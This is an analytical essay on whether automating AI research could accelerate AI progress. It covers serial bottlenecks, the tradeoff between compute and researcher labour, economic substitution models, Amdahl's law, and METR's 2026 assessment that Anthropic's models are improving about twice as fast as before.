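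Moving data between chips also sets a minimum time for a training run. A model's layers run in order, forwards to produce an output and backwards to work out the corrections, so a model with 100 layers has 200 stages in every step. If, for illustration, the chips need 20 microseconds to exchange data at each stage, a step takes at least 4 milliseconds, and a million steps take at least 67 minutes. If a run with these figures took several months, most of that time would be spent on arithmetic, and more chips could shorten it until the batch became too large to be useful.

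In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that current training runs can last three months or more. Researchers who need the finished model have to wait for the run to end. If a new model takes a year to develop, including three months for the final run, infinitely fast researchers would still need those three months, so development would be only four times as fast. If they also cut the run to one month, it would be twelve times as fast.

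Chan and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the wait for training runs. Developers can keep training an existing model instead of starting again, and they can use more efficient methods that reach a given level of ability with less training. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how much either can help. This uncertainty matters more in their scenario of rapid acceleration, where a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. A three-month run would then span as much progress as two and a half years does today.

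Further training can also require steps to be taken in order. In each step of reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and each attempt can involve a long train of thought. If each attempt takes an hour and the run has 1,000 steps, it lasts at least 42 days, unless the developer starts new attempts before the last update is ready. Faster thinking directly shortens the run by shortening each attempt.

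### Paying for speed with throughput

A developer can raise a model's thinking speed by using different chips, as OpenAI did with the Cerebras service, or by using a smaller model, which needs less computation per token but usually makes more mistakes. On given hardware, the developer also has to choose between fast answers and many answers. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many requests at once. Suppose reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds and each request adds 0.1 milliseconds. Serving one request then takes 10.1 milliseconds per token, while serving 100 requests together takes 20 milliseconds and produces 100 tokens, so each answer arrives at about half the speed but the chip produces about 50 times as many tokens per second.

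| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9,100 |

Serving one request at a time gives the fastest thinking but only about 1% of the total output. Serving a hundred at once halves the speed of each and multiplies the total output by 50.

The best setting depends on the job. The illustrative job from the first section is 20% waiting, 30% dependent thinking and 50% divisible thinking. If the slowest setting matches human speed, a thousand slow copies finish it 2.0 times as fast as one person, a single fast instance 3.7 times as fast and a hundred copies at middling speed 3.9 times as fast. With a thousand separate jobs of this kind, the thousand slow copies finish first, in the time one person needs for one job. The hundred middling-speed copies need at least 1.45 times as long.

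Shortening the chain through an insight does not reduce throughput. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in order takes 999 additions, but anyone who notices that they form 500 pairs, each adding up to 1,001, needs only one multiplication.

### When a cleverer method removes the dependence

People may think a step must wait for earlier ones when only their method makes it wait. One example is matching workers to jobs when each worker can do only some of the jobs. The textbook methods build the pairing one worker at a time. Limaye and Husfeldt (2026) call that process inherently sequential in *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC*, because each change depends on all the earlier ones.

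The problem can be solved in parallel. The method uses a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job. Each entry is a random number if the worker can do the job and zero otherwise. The table's determinant is a sum with one term for every possible way of pairing all the workers with jobs. If no complete pairing exists, every term is zero, and if one does, the random numbers make it very unlikely that the terms cancel out. Determinants can be computed quickly in parallel, so the long chain of steps is unnecessary.

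Theorists have had randomised parallel methods for matching since the 1980s. *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel method that needs no randomness and still uses a reasonable number of processors. No such method is known for a closely related problem, finding the greatest flow through a network of pipes that can have very large capacities. Commenters on Aaronson's *Bipartite matching is in NC!* note that this problem is still P-complete.

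Experts can also expect a shortcut where there probably is none. In 1997 Cristopher Moore conjectured that a fast parallel method exists for predicting a two-dimensional grid of cells in which each cell copies the majority of its neighbours. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson, 2026) showed that no such method exists unless NC equals P. The difficulty was getting two signals to cross in two dimensions without disturbing each other, and the proof solves it by encoding true and false in a signal's arrival time.

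AI developers have removed one important serial dependence from training. Older recurrent networks read a text one word after another, but transformers process all of it at once, which made training on huge numbers of chips practical. However, transformers have a fixed depth, which limits how many steps they can compute in sequence before producing each word. Written reasoning now makes up for this limit, so some of the serial work has moved from training to use.

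AI systems may find more such shortcuts, but their record is mixed, which makes c the hardest of the three shares to forecast. In June 2026, the coding theorist Yeyuan Chen told GPT-5.5 Pro which earlier paper held the key to the matching result, and it still failed to reproduce the proof. Five months later, AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP. A shortcut also helps slower thinkers once they know about it. A person who uses the pairing trick to add the numbers from 1 to 1,000 no longer has a long chain of steps that a faster machine could finish sooner.

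## A hypothetical AI lab staffed by fast copies on fixed hardware

An AI lab can make its researchers think faster, but it still has to wait for experiments. An experiment usually means training a model with one thing changed and checking whether the result is better, which takes chips and time no matter who had the idea. In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, and asked them to estimate how much that wait would matter.

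The scenario replaces each employee with 30 copies that think 30 times faster, while computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate. The copies are assumed to run on extra chips, separate from those used for experiments and training. The estimates therefore don't account for a real company's need to divide its chips between copies and experiments.

### Five estimates

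The researchers first picked a large project from their past and guessed how much sooner the copies would have finished it. They then guessed how long the copies would take to make several years' worth of the field's normal progress. The table shows their answers as speedups.

| Researcher | One past project | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for 3 years' worth of progress, 2 to 2.5 for 10 years', 3 for 30 years' |
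| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 for 10 years' |
| 5 | No figure | 3 for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for 10 years' |

These guesses imply very different waiting shares. If thinking is at least 30 times as fast but a project finishes only 1.5 times as fast, waiting must have taken up about two-thirds of the project's original time. If the project finishes ten times as fast, the waiting share was 7% to 10%.

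Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so even abundant thinking would not speed things up enormously. They disagreed much more about how much extra thinking could get out of each experiment. If no experiment had a bug, one researcher expected the experimental part of a project to go 5% faster, while two others expected it to go two to five times faster. One expected a 5% speedup from running every experiment at the smallest useful scale, while another expected a tenfold speedup.

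Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the experiments. Small experiments mostly take as long as the code takes to write, so fast copies would help a lot there. Large ones lose little time to bugs, because researchers have usually fixed them at a smaller scale. But some methods have no visible effect on small models. For example, training on human feedback works for GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2 at all. One researcher thought that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as noisy results allow. Another suggestion was that copies able to read the whole research literature could choose far better than any person.

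The speedups also change with the length of the forecast. Researcher 4's speedup falls from 10 to about 3, while Researcher 1's doubles. One interviewee expected copies to use up the available improvements and then get diminishing returns without more chips. Another expected a change as large as the invention of the transformer within three to ten years, which would give a fast workforce plenty to explore.

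Five people from the interviewers' own networks are weak evidence for a forecast, and Forethought thinks they represent researchers who expect fast progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a larger interview study, reports that compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem and others as a physical barrier. Two thought the harder problem was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce many ideas.

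### A formula for replacing chips with thinking

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a formula called the constant-elasticity production function. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

progress = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power for experiments, L is the amount of thinking, and the result is the speed of progress, all as multiples of today's levels. The weight α measures how much compute matters at the starting point. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily thinking replaces compute, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

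Suppose the chips stay fixed, so that K = 1, and set ρ to −1. The formula becomes

progress = 1 / (α + (1 − α)/L)

This is Amdahl's law, where 1 − α is the share that gets faster and L is its speedup. The overall speedup can't exceed 1/α, which is 2 with equal weights.

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays as slow as before. A ρ closer to zero means that extra thinking also gets more out of the same chips, for instance by stopping hopeless experiments early. The ceiling for any negative ρ is α^(1/ρ), which rises steeply as ρ approaches zero. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), known as Cobb-Douglas, and there is no ceiling. With equal weights, 100 times the thinking then gives 10 times the progress, and 10,000 times the thinking gives 100 times the progress.

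| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speedup from 900 times the thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | None |

Forethought summarised its five interviews as a range of 2 to 20 times. In this table, that range corresponds to values of ρ from −1 to about −0.07, so the interviews hardly narrow down ρ.

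Davidson uses equal weights throughout and treats α as less important than ρ, but the ceiling is sensitive to both. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain that if a company spends efficiently, an input's weight can be inferred from its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would make α two-thirds. With a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling would then be 7.6 instead of 32, and 900 times as much thinking would make progress 4.2 times as fast instead of 10 times.

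### Copies and experiments on the same chips

The formula treats thinking and compute as separate inputs, but copies of an AI model run on chips too. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an automated company with the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. It uses a fifth of them to run 200,000 copies that work 50 times faster than people, or ten chips per copy. Suppose the company adds copies by taking chips from its experiments. The last two columns show progress relative to the starting arrangement, with equal weights.

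| Copies | Chips for copies | Chips for experiments | Progress if ρ = −1 | Progress if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2 million | 8 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 400,000 | 4 million | 6 million | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| 600,000 | 6 million | 4 million | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| 800,000 | 8 million | 2 million | 0.47 | 1.00 |

Doubling the copies speeds the company up somewhat in either case. Tripling them makes it slower than it was at the start if ρ is −1. Even under Cobb-Douglas, which sets no limit on the speedup when the chips for experiments are fixed, quadrupling the copies gives no speedup, because the experiments lose three-quarters of their chips.

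Companies have only recently had to make this choice on any scale. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running models to write its own code) had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%.

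A company with fixed hardware can still run more copies if each one needs less compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes this gain in efficiency from a gain in the copies' ability. In his model, greater ability lets AI take over more kinds of research task, but on its own it only spreads the same chips over more tasks. Greater efficiency adds AI researchers, but progress is then limited by how fast people can do the tasks that AI still can't. Without more chips or staff, progress accelerates only if both ability and efficiency improve fast enough.

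Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from published estimates, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, so a lab that has to share its chips would find acceleration harder than these results suggest.

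### What companies' spending reveals

Most estimates of ρ come from other industries. Davidson discusses an estimate by Oberfield and Raval for American manufacturing, which puts the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. That makes ρ about −0.4 and the ceiling about 6.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other in AI research, using rough data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A company that can easily use chips in place of researchers should shift its spending towards chips when they become cheaper relative to salaries. Whitfill and Wu found this shift when they counted compute in raw operations, and they estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which would mean that thinking could replace compute without limit.

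They then counted compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity was −0.1. Negative values are impossible under the theory, but this one is within the margin of error of zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking without extra experiments adds nothing.

The two versions disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Models grew faster than chips became cheaper. If researchers could easily replace large experiments, companies should have moved their spending from experiments to researchers, and they did not. But Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research compute, so the second version depends heavily on their guess that it was always the same multiple of training compute. That guess nearly fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance.

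Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They want companies to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labor to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Even honest answers might not settle much. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers would raise progress by 33% if ρ is −1 and by 41% if it is 0, and a manager would struggle to tell those apart. Yet if ρ is −1, adding researchers can never more than double progress, while if it is 0 there is no limit. Evidence from larger changes would be more useful, such as Anthropic's experience in 2026, when its researchers sped up more than its progress did.

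### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

The same difficulty is one of Forethought's main reasons for distrusting the manufacturing estimates. They come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, and automated AI research would change it by several factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a ρ closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because a factory cannot do much with a sudden influx of workers, but over the years people invent production methods that use them well. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. That is plausible for the parts they can plan by thinking, but they would still need experiments to find out whether a new research method worked.

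Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total stock of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down.

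The manufacturing studies measure only the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster, which is well inside the range the five interviewees gave for 900 times as much thinking at existing quality. So where chips are scarce, a few people with much better judgment could be worth as much as a very large number of ordinary fast copies.

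Davidson also credits Ryan Greenblatt with the argument that unlimited AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, and so run experiments without any chips set aside for experiments. Davidson concedes that this is impractical and uses it only to show that a negative ρ cannot hold in the absolute limit. On shared hardware, the copies would use far more chips than running the experiment directly.

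Davidson ends up with a ρ between −0.2 and 0, mostly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Since he bases ρ on his judgment about the ceiling, ρ isn't independent evidence about the ceiling. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He also suggests that the exact value of ρ within his range matters little at first. That is true for ten times the thinking, where the two ends of the range give speedups of 2.8 and 3.2, but at 900 times they give 10 and 30.

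Overall, he estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) by 100,000 in under a year.

### Methods that work only on large models

Davidson's argument that experiments come to need less compute depends on small experiments predicting the results of large ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for the research group Epoch AI, examined whether this held for past algorithmic improvements. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab separated improvements that help at every size from those that help only with a lot of compute. They measured each by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase computing power to get the same result without it.

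Researchers tested several methods on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three methods that work at every size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. The researchers estimated from the literature that the transformer gives large models a 10- to 50-fold gain. Josephson estimates that methods like the transformer, which are useful only at scale, account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, is a smaller example. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on models too small to be short of memory, so its value became clear only later.

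He answers Davidson that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small for a leading company, but it uses far more computing power than most researchers had a few years earlier. Progress may have continued despite the scarcity of near-frontier experiments because mid-sized experiments like these kept growing.

Josephson acknowledges a weakness in the evidence, since nearly all the large gains come from the transformer and its derivatives. One invention cannot establish how the next one will behave. The study also leaves out methods applied after the main training, which often need smaller models. Still, Cunningham and colleagues cite separate work that supports the same conclusion. It found that algorithms for the main training stage improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale.

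In the discussion under *Slow corporations*, its author suggests that an automated company short of chips could plan for a final model that uses about a thousand times less training compute than the largest it could train, and then run many experiments near that size. The company would give up the equivalent of roughly four years of algorithmic progress at today's pace, which might be worthwhile if research then went a hundred times faster.

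### The slow company

*Slow corporations* examines the reverse case, in which researchers become slower and fewer. It compares three imaginary companies that each get 10 million chip-years of computing.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mix | World's best 100 |
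| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Working time here stands for thinking speed, so the automated company represents researchers who do 50 years of thinking in one year. The post guesses that the normal company would need a tenth of its time or less to match the slow company's total progress. It argues that if losing that much thinking slows research at least tenfold, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor. Anyone who expects little from the automated company has to explain why extra thinking stops helping at just the amount today's researchers do.

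The workforce grows 50-fold in one step and only 5-fold in the other because large teams waste more effort. The post assumes a benefit of 5^0.7 from the 5-fold step and 50^0.3 from the 50-fold step, both about three.

The constant-elasticity formula shows how the symmetry could fail. Ignoring differences in quality, the slow company has 250 times less thinking than the normal one, and the automated company has 2,500 times more. With equal weights and ρ = −1, the loss slows progress about 125-fold, while the gain only doubles it. With ρ = 0, the slowdown is 16-fold and the speedup is 50-fold. A large slowdown is therefore compatible with a low ceiling on the speedup, and an even larger slowdown would be a sign of such a ceiling.

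The post considers a version of this objection, in which a farm with plenty of land suffers badly if it loses its water but gains little from having much more of it. A company that balances its spending well might be in the same position. The post argues that the range in which both inputs are useful can't be narrow, because AI research had absorbed more than a ten-million-fold increase in computing power in the 12 years since AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. It also argues that a civilisation of researchers 50 times slower than people could use the same reasoning to conclude that human speed would be no help.

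A commenter pointed out a different asymmetry. Today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips, and the slow company could not even complete a normal training run in its single week. It would do much better if its methods had developed around slow researchers. Some of its imagined failure therefore comes from not having adapted, and the automated company would not gain a matching benefit from having the opposite problem. Researchers also had years to adjust to the historical growth in compute. The thought experiment is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure of a low ceiling, but it gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 20 times to one of 5.

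### AI 2027 and the leftover tasks

*AI 2027* is a forecast in which AI systems improve one another until they reach superintelligence within a few years. In its model, AI speeds up research 5-fold once it can do all the coding, 25-fold once it matches the best researchers, and eventually 2,000-fold. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such speedups require almost every part of the work to get faster. Building an AI model also involves collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking for safety. If AI doesn't help with ten of 200 such activities, and those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster.

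The forecasters had already answered part of this. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't shorten it, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 2 for a fixed list of experiments. But AI that picks much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress. The post replies that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire after it learns to run them.

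A more damaging reply in the comments points out that once AI matches the best researchers in the forecast, there are by assumption no activities left at which people are better. If the copies are only as good as people at the last 1% but work 30 times faster, the limit on overall speedup rises from 100-fold to 3,000-fold. The post's author agreed that the objection had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of these milestones. The remaining doubt is about how soon AI will be good at everything, not about what would happen afterwards.

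The same commenter imagines a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, running a thousand times faster than people, and expects mathematics to advance more than a thousand times faster. Unlike pure mathematicians, AI researchers have to wait for experiments, so the limit on a fully automated laboratory depends on how much better its researchers can use a given number of chips. The commenter guesses that the best employee at an AI company uses compute ten times as well as the median one, and that an AI system that exceeds the best employee by twice that gap could be a hundred times better still. The second guess extrapolates well beyond the ability seen in human researchers.

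### Dividing up research as a technology

Hardware need not stay fixed either, since successful AI brings in money for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this loop together with the way advances in one field help others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity (growth without limit) within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough.

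Trammell doubts the assumption, which he finds in the standard growth models, that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. He gives the example of a robot factory that hires every engineer it can find. Its productivity will not double in ten minutes, because someone has to identify, install and test each improvement, and several rounds may be necessary. Better tools can raise this limit on the speed of progress. For example, a good enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many improvements at once.

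In his model, useful research effort equals the research inputs available or the amount that current parallelization technology can use, whichever is smaller. This is the most restrictive case of the constant-elasticity formula, with ρ at minus infinity. But research can also improve parallelization technology, and the outcome depends on how fast it does.

If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit never matters and the standard prediction of accelerating growth holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology in general, growth accelerates more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

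Because new copies need no onboarding, Trammell expects AI to begin with a large advantage. To see how long that advantage might last, take an invented example in which a laboratory has 10,000 copies and could make good use of a million. If the number of copies grows tenfold a year and the usable number only doubles, the number of copies catches up with the usable number in just under three years. From then on, useful effort doubles each year while the number of copies keeps growing tenfold.

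Faster thinking partly avoids this limit, because one fast researcher has nobody to coordinate with. More varied thinking would help too. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He notes that hardly anyone has measured how well research can be divided among workers, and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and compare their progress over a fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work, and how much that size can be increased with better coordination tools.

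A larger group gets further, so its progress would slow as the remaining improvements became harder to find, even if the agents never got in one another's way. The experiment would have to separate this effect from interference between agents. Comparing groups that do the same total amount of work, such as eight agents for three hours and one agent for 24, would help.

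## Anthropic in 2026, where researchers sped up more than progress did

In October 2026, staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An outside assessment that month found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The gap could exist because AI cannot shorten some slow steps, or because staff overestimate how much AI speeds them up. There is evidence for both.

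The assessment is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models.

### What METR measured

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

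The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast that score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
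| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row gives the results when METR changes other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

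The overall judgment also draws on evidence that METR could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with the judgment. It applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. METR is unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that Anthropic's newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that they make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model and otherwise carried on at the old pace. A reader who saw only the public models could argue that.

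METR acknowledges that the old pace may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. But Epoch AI, which designed the original index, found that the best score of any developer began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, a month after METR's comparison period begins. Anthropic's doubling is therefore measured against a period when the leading models were already improving unusually quickly, even if Anthropic was catching up for part of it.

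METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large role when progress first picked up in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs of this.

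*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the year ahead. Outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled every question.

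Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold, so it matters whether the factor is just below or just above two. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

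### How staff estimated their own speedup

The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service, in which employees voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. They follow a series of rapidly rising self-reports of labor uplift, meaning how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it.

| Model | Who answered | Reported uplift |
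|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Heavy users at Anthropic | Median 2, mean over 3 |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Median about 4 |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Staff in Slack polls | Average about 12 |

The first row comes from a LessWrong post by wunan, who suspected the numbers were inflated. The second comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The questions and respondents differed, so the rows do not form a trend. A few enthusiasts can also raise an average more than a median.

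People are poor judges of this kind of speedup. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In February, METR (2026) reported that newer models seem to speed developers up, but that its trial method had stopped giving reliable results. Researchers therefore depend more on surveys just as the uplift has become large. When METR (2026) introduced its own survey in May, it called surveys flawed but useful, and said their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

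Anthropic's earlier use of such surveys inspired little confidence. METR's (2026) review of the company's February risk report objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The company was using that survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research, so not all of the errors favoured larger claims about what the models could do.

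Even a careful respondent may be unsure what the question means. Ryan Greenblatt offers a precise version in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in response to the fourfold figure. He defines an uplift of four to mean that the company would be equally happy to give up all AI help if its technical staff could instead work four hours for every hour that passes. The extra hours apply to meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. An employee who now produces 12 times as many scripts and charts may have an uplift far below 12, since many of the scripts would not have been worth writing by hand.

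Greenblatt doubted the fourfold claim and put the figure at about 1.55, with low confidence. His formula for AI research assumes that progress rises with labor to the power 0.55, so a figure of 1.55 would make research about 1.27 times as fast. If METR is right about the autumn, uplift either grew a lot over the summer or was already higher than he thought.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much extra research the additional code could represent.

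He assumes that coding took half a researcher's time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. If research follows the Cobb-Douglas form from the previous section and depends equally on code and other work, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

Kwa found that this result hardly depends on how easily code and other work substitute for each other, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers would soon have more code than they can use, so they would move to other work and spend only 17% of their time coding. AI must then have made coding 23 times faster for code output to rise eightfold, and research output would rise 2.7-fold. With an elasticity of 2, researchers would use code in place of other work and spend 83% of their time coding. Coding would then be only 4.8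 times faster, and research output would rise 2.9-fold.

The eightfold rise in code is harder to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher who used to spend half the day on each could at most double the output of both, even if writing code took no time. Either researchers found ways to use code in place of other work, or much of the code had little value.

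Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In the 2025 trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's rough central figure is that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If that is right, the real increase in code was 4.4-fold, and the simple formula gives 2.1 times the research. People also write code they would never have bothered with before, and some write more because it has become fun. AI probably helps least with the riskiest code, where a mistake could ruin a large training run.

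Kwa still concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the work of Anthropic's researchers, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that after discounting wordiness and nearly worthless code, there might be only about 2.5 times as much real code, which would mean 1.6 times as much research.

These figures are for the spring and exclude help with non-coding tasks. They are well below 12, but they don't directly contradict a poll from some months later about a more capable model.

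### From doubled progress back to tenfold labor

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons in three steps about how much faster researchers would have to work for a company's models to improve twice as fast.

The first separates software from chips. A model's ability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently the training method uses that power. Researchers can improve only the efficiency. If computing power and efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, their combined growth was ninefold. Progress at twice that pace means 81-fold growth in a year. If computing power still grows threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of the old gains in one. If efficiency had supplied two-thirds of past progress instead of half, it would need to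 improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

In her second step, which accounts for experiments, she assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, so research speed rises with the square root of labor when compute is fixed. Making efficiency improve two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much labor.

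The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, and each new one takes more work. Growth in staff and chips made up for this at the old pace but can't at the new one. A labor uplift of four to nine would have been enough at the start, but after several months of faster progress it has to be higher. Cotra estimates about ten, with a lot of uncertainty.

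Her ten is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, and she calls the match surprising. The match gives the polls some support, but the range on each of her steps is wide enough that five or twenty would also have been reasonable. Kwa calculates that a much smaller uplift, 3.5, is enough for a doubling. He goes directly from labor to the overall speed of research, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. Most of the difference comes from Cotra's first and third steps, which he leaves out.

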